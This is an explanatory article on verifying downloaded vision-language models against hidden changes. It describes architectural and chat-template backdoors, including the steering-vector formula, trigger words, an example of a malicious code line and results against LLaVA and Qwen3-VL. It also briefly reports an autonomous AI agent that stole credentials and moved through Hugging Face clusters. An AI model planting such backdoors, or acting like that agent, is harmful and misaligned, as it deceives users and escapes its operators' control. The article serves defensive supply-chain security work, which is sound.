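# Verifying open-weight vision-language models against undisclosed changes by their providers

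## What a downloaded vision-language model contains and who could change it

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text together and usually replies in text. People use VLMs to read scanned documents, describe photographs or answer questions about charts. Many VLMs are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters, or weights, even if the developer has not released the training data and code. Most downloads come from model hubs, websites where anyone with an account can post a model. Hugging Face runs the largest, which hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026).

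A model artifact is everything a user downloads to run a model: the weights, the configuration, any program code, the tokenizer (which cuts text into units the model can process), the image processor and the chat template (which arranges a conversation into the format the model expects). A change to any of these can alter the model's answers, so anyone checking whether a model matches its description needs to know what each part does and who could have changed it.

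### From an image and a question to an answer

LLaVA-1.5-7B is a convenient example because its design is simple. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from an image encoder called CLIP, a small connecting module and a language model called Vicuna (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The "7B" stands for roughly seven billion parameters, nearly all of them in the language model.

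Suppose a user submits a photograph of a street and asks what the sign says. The image processor resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and rescales its colour values. The encoder divides the result into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels square. It represents each patch as a vector of 1,024 numbers and revises these vectors through 24 successive layers. The software takes the output of the second-to-last layer, as specified in Hugging Face's *llava-1.5-7b-hf / config.json*. The connecting module, two small layers with a nonlinear function between them, then converts each vector to 4,096 numbers, the same length as the vectors Vicuna uses for words.

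The chat template puts the question into the format that the model saw in training. Hugging Face's *LLaVa* gives this format as the word "USER", a placeholder for the image, the question and the word "ASSISTANT". The tokenizer turns this text into tokens, which are numbered units from a fixed vocabulary. The software expands the placeholder to 576 positions and fills them with the image vectors. Vicuna has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). They process the image and words as one sequence and score every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks a token, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

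A model's architecture is the set of operations it performs and how they connect, not the values of its weights. A computational graph represents the architecture as a network of operations through which data flows. In LLaVA, the step that reads the output of the second-to-last encoder layer is part of the graph, while the numbers stored in that layer are weights.

Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has the same three parts but connects them in more places. Its connecting module compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model also takes features from three levels of the image encoder, passes them through separate connecting modules and adds the results to the intermediate vectors of the first three language-model layers. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) reports that in the 8B model these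 levels are the layers numbered 8, 16 and 24 in a 27-layer encoder, and that the language model has 36 layers.

The Qwen team calls this mechanism DeepStack, after an earlier design, but the name covers more than one computation. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared nine models and found three independent implementations. The original DeepStack feeds in extra, higher-resolution crops of the picture. Qwen's version feeds in the same patches as they appear at different depths of the encoder. IBM's Granite does something similar and also samples the encoder's final features in several ways. A user who wants to check the computation therefore needs something more exact than the name to check it against.

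### The files and what they control

Model hubs store each model in a repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. The table covers the main files of LLaVA-1.5-7B as of April 2025, with sizes from Hugging Face's *llava-1.5-7b-hf*. The last row describes files that other repositories have but this one lacks.

| File | What it controls | Data or program |
|---|---|---|
| Three .safetensors files (14.1 GB together) | The values of the weights | Data |
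| config.json (950 bytes) | Which architecture to build, its dimensions, which encoder layer to read | Data, but it determines which code runs |
| tokenizer.json and related files (about 4 MB) | How text becomes tokens | Data |
| preprocessor_config.json (505 bytes) | Resizing, cropping and colour scaling of images | Data |
| processor_config.json (173 bytes) | How many positions an image occupies in the text | Data |
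| generation_config.json (141 bytes) | Default settings for producing the answer | Data |
| chat_template.json (701 bytes) | The text placed around the user's messages | Program, run whenever the software formats a conversation |
| modeling and configuration files ending in .py | The operations themselves | Program, run when the model loads and each time it answers |

Weights make up more than 99.9% of the download, but editing one of the small files can also change what the model computes. For example, config.json uses the number −2 to select the second-to-last encoder layer. If someone changed it to −1, the model would use the last layer instead, which it wasn't trained to do. The weights would still load without an error because the vectors would still have 1,024 numbers each.

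The repository contains no Python code, and neither does Qwen's repository for the 2B Qwen3-VL model. The operations come from Transformers, a software library maintained by Hugging Face. For each architecture it supports, the library has a modeling file that defines the layers and their mathematics, and it fills in the dimensions from the configuration, as Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes. A reference implementation is code for an architecture that is maintained by someone other than the model's distributor. An architecture can have several, so the same weights can run under different code. For example, vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, has its own code for Qwen3-VL, *qwen3_vl*.

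Other repositories include their own Python files, or provider-supplied code, usually because the architecture is too new for the library. An entry called auto_map in config.json tells the loader which class to use. The format shown in Hugging Face's *Customizing models* can include a repository name, so the code can be in a different repository from the weights. Transformers runs this code only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code, which Hugging Face advises only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code the user has read. Siddiq and colleagues note that the code then runs with the same privileges as any other local Python program. It could steal passwords, a danger that malware scanners look for, or it could change only what the model computes, without affecting the rest of the computer.

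Some model files that look like data can contain code. Older weight files use a Python format called pickle, which can run code as it loads. The safetensors format avoids this by holding only numbers and their labels. Chat templates look like settings but are small programs. They are written in Jinja, which has conditions and loops (Hugging Face, *Writing a chat template*), so a template can insert extra text whenever a certain phrase occurs in the user's message. A properly restricted engine prevents the template from reading files or opening network connections, but the template can still change the model's input. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, used altered templates to change the answers of eighteen language models without changing the weights.

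Many users download a compressed version of the model instead of these separate files. Quantization, the usual compression method, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, packs the weights, tokenizer, architecture settings and chat template into one file. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face, with 3,130 distinct chat templates among them. Developers typically publish a model at full precision and leave the compressed versions to volunteers and small companies, so users have often never heard of the person who converted their copy.

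### Who could make an undisclosed change

Undisclosed changes can be careless or well meant, but the most worrying kind is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular input, the trigger, appears. A weight backdoor is in the values of the weights and leaves the architecture unchanged, whereas an architectural backdoor is in the operations the model performs. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) built architectural backdoors for several models, including LLaVA and Qwen3-VL.

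What a user can do about undisclosed changes depends on what they can compare the downloaded files against. A checksum is a short value computed from a file with a cryptographic hash, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. A signature is a cryptographic statement that a named party vouched for a particular set of checksums. A provenance record is a signed account of how an artifact was made, from what inputs and by whom. All three trace a file back to some party and are only as trustworthy as that party.

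The original provider, the organisation that trained the model and first published it, can alter everything, including the training itself. There is no earlier copy to compare with, and checksums and signatures only confirm that the user has exactly what the provider made. The user can still compare the model with its published description, a reference implementation if there is one, and the separately published models from which the provider started. The starting models are of limited use for this. Qwen's developers froze the image encoder and the language model only in the first stage of training and updated all the weights afterwards, so differences are to be expected throughout.

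Repackagers redistribute a model after converting, compressing, fine-tuning or otherwise changing it. The LLaVA repository in the table is itself a repackager's copy, since contributors to Transformers converted the model from Liu and colleagues' original release. A repackager can alter any file in its own copy, but here the user has a proper baseline in the original provider's files. The trouble is that honest repackaging changes files too:

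- Unsloth's *Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct-FP8* openly advertises fixes to the chat template.
- The configuration in Unsloth's *llava-1.5-7b-hf* is 4.91 kB long, about five times the length of the file in the table. A converter that writes out default settings could account for that, but only a line-by-line reading would settle it.
- An upload by the user cdreetz, in *Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct*, keeps the original model's name and mentions a changed configuration value only in the upload message.

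A failed checksum therefore proves little about intent, and a good description of the conversion is more useful. The card of one third-party copy, *Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct-fp8*, lists the tool and its version. It states that the conversion compressed 252 weight matrices in the language model and left the image encoder, the connecting module and the word embeddings at their original precision. The count fits the architecture, which has seven such matrices in each of 36 layers. A user could compare the uncompressed parts with Qwen's release number by number, and the compressed parts to within rounding error. Qwen also publishes its own compressed version, so some users do not need a third-party conversion. Siddiq and colleagues include a tampered download mirror or local cache among their threat scenarios, which is equivalent to a repackager the user does not know about. Comparing the files with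 the original checksums exposes this tampering.

Someone who has taken over an account can replace any file in a trusted repository without changing the repository's name or download count. A small replacement may go unnoticed among routine changes. By April 2025 the LLaVA repository had 45 recorded changes by ten contributors, and its chat template and main tokenizer file were months newer than its weights. By default, the loader fetches the latest version. A user who noted the identifier of an earlier version can request that version and compare it with the latest. A signature also helps if the signing key was never accessible from the stolen account.

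The last party is someone who controls a conversion tool, for instance by slipping code into a program that many repackagers use for quantization. This person could alter the weights, configuration or template of every model the tool converts. Repackagers, and any original provider that compressed its own model with the tool, would then unknowingly sign and publish the altered version. Briglia and colleagues cite a similar attack on shared AI software, the compromise of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to language models. The user still has the uncompressed original and can repeat the conversion to check the result, but would need an independent tool, because the compromised one would make the same alteration again and the two results would match.

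### Three claims that need separate evidence

"This is the real model" can mean that the files are the published ones, that the computation matches its description, or that the model has no undisclosed behaviour. It is easy to treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

A user can have exactly the published files and still run a different computation. This can happen innocently, as with LLaVA. Hugging Face notes that its version matches the original implementation's scores only if the user turns on the image-processor setting do_pad, which pads the picture to a square. With the setting off, the model can receive a different picture from the one the original code would have supplied, even though every file is genuine and every checksum matches. A dishonest provider could publish modeling code with an extra operation, and the checksums would still match because they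 would be computed from the altered code.

A model can also have undisclosed behaviour even when its computation is exactly as described. With a weight backdoor, the operations and connections all match the technical report, but training has given the weights a hidden response to some trigger. An altered chat template has a similar effect from outside the graph, because it runs before the model's computation begins.

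A failed file check also doesn't settle the other two questions. The configuration file in cdreetz's copy differs from the published one, but if the fix does only what its label suggests, the model may still behave as its developers intended. Compression changes the numbers in the computation and sometimes the quality of the answers. On a test of school mathematics, the maker of the third-party copy measured 84.3% for the original, 84.4% for the 8-bit version and 78.9% for a 4-bit version. The 4-bit version's lower score reflects a change in behaviour, but the model card discloses it, so users can decide whether to accept it.

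## How a change to the architecture can hide behaviour

Most research on backdoors concerns the weights. In BadNets, an early attack, the attacker adds a small mark to some of the training pictures and gives them wrong labels. The model learns to respond to the mark, and this response is stored in its weights, where later training can weaken it. An architectural backdoor needs no such training, because the attacker adds operations to the model instead.

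### Backdoors that survive retraining

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), using small image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Their trigger was a checkerboard of three by three pixels in the bottom left corner. They added a second route from the input picture straight to a late layer, with no learned weights along it. This route delivers values close to zero for an ordinary picture and very large values for one with the checkerboard. The network adds these values to its own intermediate results, so when the checkerboard is present they outweigh whatever the earlier layers computed.

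The route has to begin at the input image because the attacker does not know what weights the user will end up with. A checkerboard has the same pixel values whatever the weights are, but nobody can predict which values will represent it after several learned layers. A reviewer can look for a direct connection of this kind, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture that has one. This rule is harder to apply to a VLM such as Qwen3-VL, where legitimate connections also carry image features past several layers.

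On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the altered network classified 80.2% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 81.4% for an unaltered one. Adding the checkerboard to the pictures cut its accuracy to 10.0%, no better than guessing, while the unaltered network still reached 77.8%. BadNets, the older attack, cut accuracy to 10.1%, so the architectural attack was no more harmful to someone who uses a model exactly as downloaded. Each figure comes from the best of 50 trained models.

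Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that an architectural backdoor survived further training better than backdoors in the weights. They took networks trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. The BadNets backdoor faded slowly, and a backdoor made by editing the weights by hand vanished after one pass through the data, but the architectural backdoor remained. They then discarded all the weights and trained the same architectures from scratch to recognise twelve celebrities. This removed both weight backdoors, as expected, but the checkerboard trigger still cut the architecturally altered network's accuracy about eightfold, and in the examples they show, the network labelled every face as Will Smith.

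This first design could make the model answer wrongly, but the attacker could not choose which wrong answer it gave. It could also fail if something in the training images triggered it by accident, since the weights could then learn to cancel it. But the attacker needs very little access. In the conference version, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out that the attack uses only standard network operations and requires strictly less than the ability to run arbitrary code. An ordinary malware scanner would therefore not detect it.

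Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed most of the limits. They showed that fixed operations can recognise any pattern the attacker picks, and that the backdoor can force a particular answer. They also gave an argument for why retraining cannot help. Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, and let d(x) be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered network returns

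f(x) · (1 − d(x)).

This product equals f(x) on ordinary inputs and zero on triggered inputs, whatever weights f contains. Retraining doesn't remove this behaviour because it changes f but not the multiplication. Adding triggered examples to the training data would not help either, since no gradient reaches the weights when the output is fixed at zero.

The guarantee assumes that the trigger reaches the detector intact. Langford and colleagues disrupted their own backdoors by placing a small learned layer in front of the network and another behind it. The front layer distorts the trigger before it reaches the detector. The hidden operations remain, but the attacker no longer knows which input would activate them.

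Langford and colleagues also sorted architectural backdoors into twelve types by combining three choices. The detector can use stored constants or operations alone. Its signal can travel to the point of use on a separate path, inside the network's normal data, or by switching between the two. The attacker can aim for a specific result or for any failure. The path matters most to someone inspecting a computational graph, because a separate path appears as an extra branch, while a signal inside the normal data adds no branch of its own.

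They built all twelve types into ResNet18, a common image classifier, and trained them on CIFAR-10. Every type worked on every triggered input and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. When they trained clean and altered networks from the same random starting point, the weights were identical to the last bit, so nobody could have told the networks apart by their weights. Eleven types increased the running time by 3.5% to 8%, which a user could easily attribute to other causes, but the twelfth made the network more than a hundred times slower.

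Few users will ever retrain a downloaded VLM, so another result from Langford and colleagues is more relevant here. They added backdoors to an already trained ResNet18 that scored 92.96%. Accurate detectors left the score unchanged, and the least accurate lowered it by about two percentage points. A repackager could therefore add such a backdoor to someone else's finished model without any training data.

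### Reaching other users' requests

Companies that serve a model to many people usually process requests in batches to make better use of the hardware. Each answer should depend only on its own request. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, altered language models so that a request containing a trigger makes answers depend on other requests in the batch.

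The paper describes three attacks. "Get" gives the attacker a copy of another user's answer without changing the original. "Set" replaces the other user's answer with one the attacker controls. Neither recovers the other user's question, because the model has already processed it before the copying begins. "Steer" shifts the model's internal numbers for the other user's request, which can make the model refuse, give a hostile reply, or expose the question by repeating it before answering.

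Get and Set move data from one place in the batch to another, so they succeed whenever the trigger fires, and Küchler and colleagues ran no separate experiments on them. Steering is less certain to work, and they tested it on 100 text samples with three models, altering different layers in turn. At the best layer, the altered models repeated the user's input in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 8% for the originals. Induced refusals reached 100% on all three models at the best layer, but only 9% on Gemma-2B-IT at the worst. Reporting the best layer is fair, since an attacker can run the same comparison before releasing the model.

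The danger depends on how people run the model. An attacker normally cannot choose whose requests share a batch, so it is hard to target a particular person. Someone who runs the model alone on their own computer has no other users to expose.

Küchler and colleagues also wrote a program that traces which users' data could influence which outputs. They ran it on 1,680 models from Hugging Face in ONNX, a format that stores a model as a computational graph. It proved that 361 kept users' data separate and found leaks in 269. The leaks were accidental and occurred because a compression step measured the range of values across the whole batch instead of within each request. Exploiting them would probably be difficult. The program could not classify the remaining models because it works only with fixed input sizes and a rule for every operation in the graph.

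Each proof holds only for the input size tested. It covers only the mixing of data between users, so a backdoor that changes the answer to a user's own question would pass.

### The attack on vision-language models

Briglia and colleagues built a backdoor of that sort, and describe it as the first architectural backdoor for VLMs to work by steering. The claim needs a small qualification because one of the three models that Küchler and colleagues steered, Qwen2-VL-2B, is a VLM, although they gave it only text. Briglia and colleagues were the first to test the idea on questions about pictures, and they tested it on a much wider range of tasks.

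Their change is a single addition. A hidden state, h, is the list of numbers that one layer of a model passes to the next. At one chosen layer, the altered model replaces h with

h + s · T(x).

Here x is the input, and T(x) is 1 if the trigger occurs in the text and 0 otherwise. The steering vector s is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as h, that the attacker prepares before releasing the model.

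Suppose that a hidden state has only three numbers, h = (0.8, −0.3, 1.1), and that s = (−1.0, 2.0, 0.5). A later layer subtracts the first number from the second, and the model refuses to answer if the result is positive.

- Without the trigger, T(x) = 0. The model adds (0, 0, 0), and the hidden state is still (0.8, −0.3, 1.1). The later layer gets −0.3 − 0.8 = −1.1, and the model answers.
- With the trigger, T(x) = 1. The hidden state becomes (−0.2, 1.7, 1.6). The later layer gets 1.7 − (−0.2) = 1.9, and the model refuses.

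In the first case, every later layer receives the same numbers as in the original model, so the final answer is the same. In the actual implementation, T can be slightly above zero, but a difference that small normally disappears in rounding. A real hidden state is much longer, and no single subtraction determines whether the model refuses. But Briglia and colleagues build on earlier research which found that refusal in language models largely depends on one direction in the hidden state. Pushing the state far enough in that direction makes the model refuse harmless requests.

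The table gives the main results that Briglia and colleagues report. FineVision and TextVQA are collections of questions about pictures, and VHD11K and HOD are collections of harmful images. BLIP is a model that finds pictures to match a written query. Stable Diffusion and FLUX generate pictures from text. They use the same kinds of text encoder (the component that turns a prompt into numbers) as VLMs, though they are not VLMs in the sense used here.

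| Attacker's aim | Model | Trigger | Test | Result with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless requests | LLaVA-1.5-7B | "image" | FineVision (20,559 questions); TextVQA (5,730) | 98.7%; 99.8% refused |
| Refuse harmless requests | Qwen3-VL-8B | "image" | Same | 100%; 100% refused |
| Judge harmful images harmless | Both | "image" | VHD11K (9,000 images); HOD (10,631) | 100% on both |
| Identify other cars as BMWs | LLaVA; Qwen3-VL | "car" | 7,517 photographs of other makes | 99.8%; 99.1% |
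| Return more pictures of women | BLIP | "male" or "female" | Captions from COCO, a set of everyday photographs | Women in top result: 15.2% before, 65.1% after |
| Return more pictures of men | BLIP | "male" or "female" | Same | Men in top result: 30.8% before, 75.9% after |
| Add violence to generated pictures | Stable Diffusion 2.1; 3.5; FLUX-1 | Cyrillic "о" in the word "of" | 10,481 COCO captions | 27.0%; 52.4%; 91.4% |

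Accuracy on questions without the trigger stayed the same for LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. This follows from the formula, so it is little evidence of how well the researchers tuned the attack. Users therefore cannot detect the attack with a standard benchmark, however long, unless its questions happen to contain the trigger.

The safety test shows that the trigger can disable a harmful-image filter, but not that it specifically reverses the model's judgement of harm. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer about a harmful image began with "No". All the test images were harmful, so a trigger that made the model answer "No" to everything would also have scored 100%.

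The strength of the vector in the brand attack needed careful adjustment. Making it too strong reduced the attack's success rate on LLaVA from 99.8% to zero and caused Qwen3-VL to produce incoherent text.

The bias made BLIP less accurate in the search task. Biasing it towards women cut the share of queries for which it ranked the correct picture first from 34.8% to 11.7%, and biasing it towards men cut that share from 44.8% to 15.6%. A shop or archive that used the altered model might notice the poor search results before it noticed the bias.

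On COCO captions, the trigger raised the share of pictures showing nudity from under 1% to 19.3% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 90.5% for FLUX. Briglia and colleagues suggest that newer generators are more exposed because they have a second, more expressive text encoder, T5, alongside the older CLIP. Their figures complicate this explanation, because they multiplied the vector by eight for FLUX and by one for Stable Diffusion. On a separate set of 463 prompts, with the multiplier at one for both, FLUX showed nudity in 18.1% of pictures and Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 68.0%. By that comparison, FLUX is less susceptible to the change, and its higher rate on COCO captions comes from the larger multiplier. The gap also depends on the prompts. On a set of 44, Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed nudity in 77.3% of pictures and FLUX, at full strength, in 75.0%.

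### One text encoder in several products

Developers rarely build every part of a model themselves. All three image generators in the study use a version of CLIP to encode the prompt, and two of them also use T5. In the Transformers library, one modeling file defines every CLIP text encoder. An attacker who alters that file on a machine can therefore affect every program there that loads it, whether for image generation or image search. This is possible even if the companies behind those programs trained their own parts honestly and checked them well.

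This spread has limits. LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder, so a change to CLIP's text encoder would not affect it. For LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, Briglia and colleagues altered the language model instead. The steering vector also has to suit the encoder that receives it, and they set its strength separately for each generator. Their experiments show that a change to shared code can reach several products, but they give less support to the idea that one altered encoder would have the same effect in all of them.

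Altered code can also arrive separately from the model. Briglia and colleagues describe both provider-supplied code in a model repository and a Python package advertised as a faster version of Qwen3-VL. A developer could install the package directly or as a dependency of another project. Programs that load the model afterwards may then use the attacker's definitions. Someone who inspected only the model's repository would miss this.

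### Why fine-tuning may leave the change in place

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's learned weights. The detector in Briglia and colleagues' attack has no learned weights, and the model stores the steering vector as values that training does not update. After fine-tuning, the altered model still adds the vector whenever the trigger appears.

Whether the addition still has the intended effect depends on the later layers, which fine-tuning does change. Briglia and colleagues argue that the detector persists but report no fine-tuning experiment. Light fine-tuning probably leaves the directions in the hidden state much as they were, so it may not disable the attack. The attacker derived s from one particular set of weights, so after retraining from scratch, adding s would push the hidden state in an arbitrary direction. The model might then fail on triggered inputs, but probably not in the way the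 attacker wanted. The checkerboard backdoor does not have this problem because it only has to cause disruption.

A common trigger would also make the backdoor easier to train away. If the word "image" appeared throughout the fine-tuning data, the model would keep refusing questions that have proper answers in the data, and training would push the later layers to compensate. Bober-Irizar and colleagues saw learned weights cancel backdoors this way when they used an automated search to design backdoored architectures. All the backdoors that relied on realistic pictures disappeared within a few rounds of training.

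*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) of the Alan Turing Institute in London, gives two figures on persistence that are more dramatic, but neither could be confirmed in the papers credited with them. The survey credits Langford and colleagues with an experiment in which an architectural backdoor kept a 96.2% success rate after full retraining on ImageNet, a large image collection, while a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%. The 2024 preprint contains neither the experiment nor the 96.2% figure. It tests the twelve types on CIFAR-10, and its case for surviving any retraining is the mathematical argument above. Anyone citing the figure would first need to find it in the conference version, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2025).

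The survey also states that Bober-Irizar and colleagues removed the checkerboard branch and saw the attack's success rate fall from 100% to 2%. Their 2022 paper reports no such experiment, so it doesn't support the claimed drop. Removing the branch should still stop the attack, since no other part of the network is designed to respond to the trigger.

The survey's "twelve categories" can also cause confusion because they do not correspond to the twelve in Langford and colleagues' scheme. Childress and colleagues present their list as an adaptation of that scheme, but they sort attacks mainly by where the change enters, such as the design, the compiler or an automated architecture search.

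### Common words, rare characters and real attacks

The trigger determines which users would set off the backdoor. People often use the word "image" when they ask a VLM about a picture, so a released model that refused nearly every such question would draw complaints within hours. So would a search tool that changed its results whenever someone typed "male" or "female". The experiments with these words show how strongly steering can change a model's answers, but not that such a backdoor would stay hidden.

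Briglia and colleagues prepared the safety attack using the prompt "Is this image harmful?", which already contains the trigger word. A test of ordinary accuracy would need a different prompt, but they do not report one in their account of the experiment.

The Cyrillic "о" is a more realistic trigger. It looks the same as the Latin letter, but the computer stores it as a different character. Someone typing in English would almost never produce it, so ordinary use and benchmarks would leave the backdoor inactive. However, somebody has to put the character into the prompt. The attacker could include it in their own requests, for instance to get forbidden pictures out of a commercial generator, or plant it in text that other people copy. The risk to a particular user depends on whether outsiders can influence the text that reaches the model.

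Briglia and colleagues' work is a laboratory demonstration. They kept the altered LLaVA model in a private repository and did not try to get it into anyone's product. In their study, as in Langford and colleagues', most people who reviewed the altered code missed the backdoor. The absence of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that no such backdoors exist.

A scanner from the security company Protect AI examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 alerts on 51,700 models, according to Childress and colleagues. The total covers every kind of unsafe or suspicious content, and they do not say how many alerts concerned architecture. One alert that did was for SoccerTwos.onnx, a publicly available model file. Childress and colleagues call the company's findings the first confirmed examples in the wild in one passage, but in another they describe the flagged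 models as only suspicious, because nobody has publicly shown that an input can activate the hidden branches. The second description fits the evidence they cite.

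## Confirming that the files are the published ones

Checking the files is the easiest test and should come first. It takes minutes and requires no understanding of how the model works. It can reveal a backdoor that somebody added after the provider published the files, but not one that the provider put in them.

In joint guidance in October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA advised companies that run open-weight models to use cryptographic signatures to verify where a model's files came from before testing how it behaves. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes their advice to "establish provenance before behavior". They reason that testing a file shows how it behaves but does not identify it. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safety training and leave its scores on ordinary tasks intact, so a good benchmark result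 does not show that a copy is the original. Also, a company that tests a model without recording which files it tested cannot know whether the results apply to the files it later runs.

### The procedure

1. Choose one revision of the repository and write down its full identifier.
2. Download that revision and compute a checksum for every file.
3. Get the expected checksums from the provider by a separate route.
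4. Compare the two lists, looking for missing and extra files as well as different values.
5. If the provider signs its models, verify the signature and confirm that the signer is the right one.

A revision is one saved state of a repository. Hugging Face's repositories use Git, a version-control system that computes each revision's identifier from its contents and history. The name "main" points to the newest revision, and an owner can move a label such as "v1.0" from one revision to another, so only the full identifier always refers to the same files. If the configuration takes its code from a second repository, the user also has to specify that repository's revision by its full identifier, using the separate Transformers setting code_revision.

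The usual hash function is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a value of 64 characters. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) timed hashing on a server with 128 virtual processors. A repository of 14.0 GB, about the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B, took 0.88 seconds. The largest repository, Llama-3.1-405B at 2,276 GB, took 32 minutes, because reading from disk slows the process once the files no longer fit in memory. Hashing will take longer on a laptop, but normally less time than downloading the files.

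Getting the checksum from a separate source matters because anyone who can replace a file on a hub may also be able to replace the checksum displayed beside it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July 2026 in which an autonomous AI agent collected credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters. The company found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models. If the intruder had altered one, a user could have detected the change with a checksum from the provider's own website or from a colleague who had downloaded the model earlier. Stolen accounts create the same problem on a smaller scale. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, and note that some maintainers can change hundreds of models.

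The checksums also have to come from the right organisation. In spring 2026 a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter impersonated OpenAI's openai/privacy-filter. Its creators copied the description almost word for word and added a script that installed data-stealing malware on Windows computers. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the repository reached the top of the hub's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the figure. Comparing the downloaded files with checksums from the same page would not have exposed the impersonation, because the two would have matched.

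### Why the revision has to be fixed

A repository can be harmless when a user first tries it and dangerous a few weeks later. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan on 26 November 2026 of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, which together had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Fewer people than that may have been affected, since one person can download a model several times.

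An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the five, the first on 14 November and the second two days later, according to GIGAZINE's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*. Each was a GGUF file with a Windows remote-access program stored after the weights, where model-running software never reads. At first nothing in either file could start the program. On 26 November Mir2k replaced both chat templates, and the models' replies then began to include requests that users run a command that would extract and launch the program.

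Anyone who had pinned a revision from before that date would have kept the old template, while users whose software fetched the newest version would have received the malicious one under the same name. Replacing the template also changed the GGUF file's checksum, so anyone who had recorded the old checksum would have noticed the difference when they downloaded the file again.

Pinning would not have given these users a clean model. Düzgün and GIGAZINE both report that the hidden program was in the first uploads, although 黃, in the Hong Kong news report *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, describes the early files as clean. A pinned revision protects only against later changes, so it also doesn't help someone who first downloads the model after the change. 黃 reports that the download count had risen to 2,807 by 29 November, when Hugging Face had removed all five repositories.

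Five in 3.27 million is also a poor guide to how often providers or repackagers alter models. All five were GGUF files with malicious chat templates, and the detection tool released with the study looks for such templates and for hidden bytes. The count could miss a changed line of modeling code elsewhere on the hub.

Pinning also makes the user miss legitimate corrections. A sensible approach is to treat each update as a new download, compare its file list with the old one, and read any small files that have changed before moving to the new revision.

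### One changed line of code

Suppose that a repository contains only weights, a configuration file and provider-supplied code. One line of the code passes the hidden state through a layer:

`hidden = layer(hidden)`

Somebody changes it to:

`hidden = layer(hidden) + 8.0 * (input_ids == 1967).any()`

The new line adds 8 to every number in the hidden state if token 1967 occurs anywhere in the prompt, and zero otherwise. This is a cruder version of the addition Briglia and colleagues made, and would probably garble the answer instead of steering it. The table shows the effect on the checksums, using invented values cut to four characters.

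| Item | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 90c7 | 90c7 |
| model.safetensors | 4e1a | 4e1a |
| modeling_example.py | b32f | 07d9 |
| Whole directory | c81b | 5fa6 |

One way to get a checksum for the whole directory is to put the files in alphabetical order, join their checksums end to end, and compute a checksum of the result:

D = H(H(config) ‖ H(weights) ‖ H(code))

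Here H is the hash function and ‖ means concatenation. Only the third part has changed, but D is completely different. A careful version also includes the file names, so renaming a file changes D too.

Checking only the weight file would miss a change to any other file. A checksum of the whole directory shows that something has changed, and checksums of the individual files show which ones, so it is worth keeping both.

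If the attacker put the same line in the user's copy of the Transformers library, or in a second repository that supplies the code, none of the four values would change, so those files need their own checks. Python's package installer, pip, can refuse a package whose checksum differs from an expected value. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, a company blog post from July 2025, recommends this precaution even for the tool that verifies model signatures.

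### Whose checksum the user has

Suppose that a repackager added the line to its own copy of another provider's model. A user can discover the change by checking the modeling file against the original provider's checksums, which won't match. The repackager's checksums will match, because the repackager computed them after making the change. If the original provider added the line before the first release, its checksums will match too.

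Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest repackager can put a valid signature on an altered copy of the files.

Even the original provider's checksums are little use for a quantized model, because an honest conversion also changes the weight file. To confirm that the quantized file came from the original, someone has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bytes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most popular GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that the source weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them. But none of the 198 recorded the full build environment, which is also needed and includes the compiler, the type of processor and the settings for arithmetic. The GGUF format has no field for this information.

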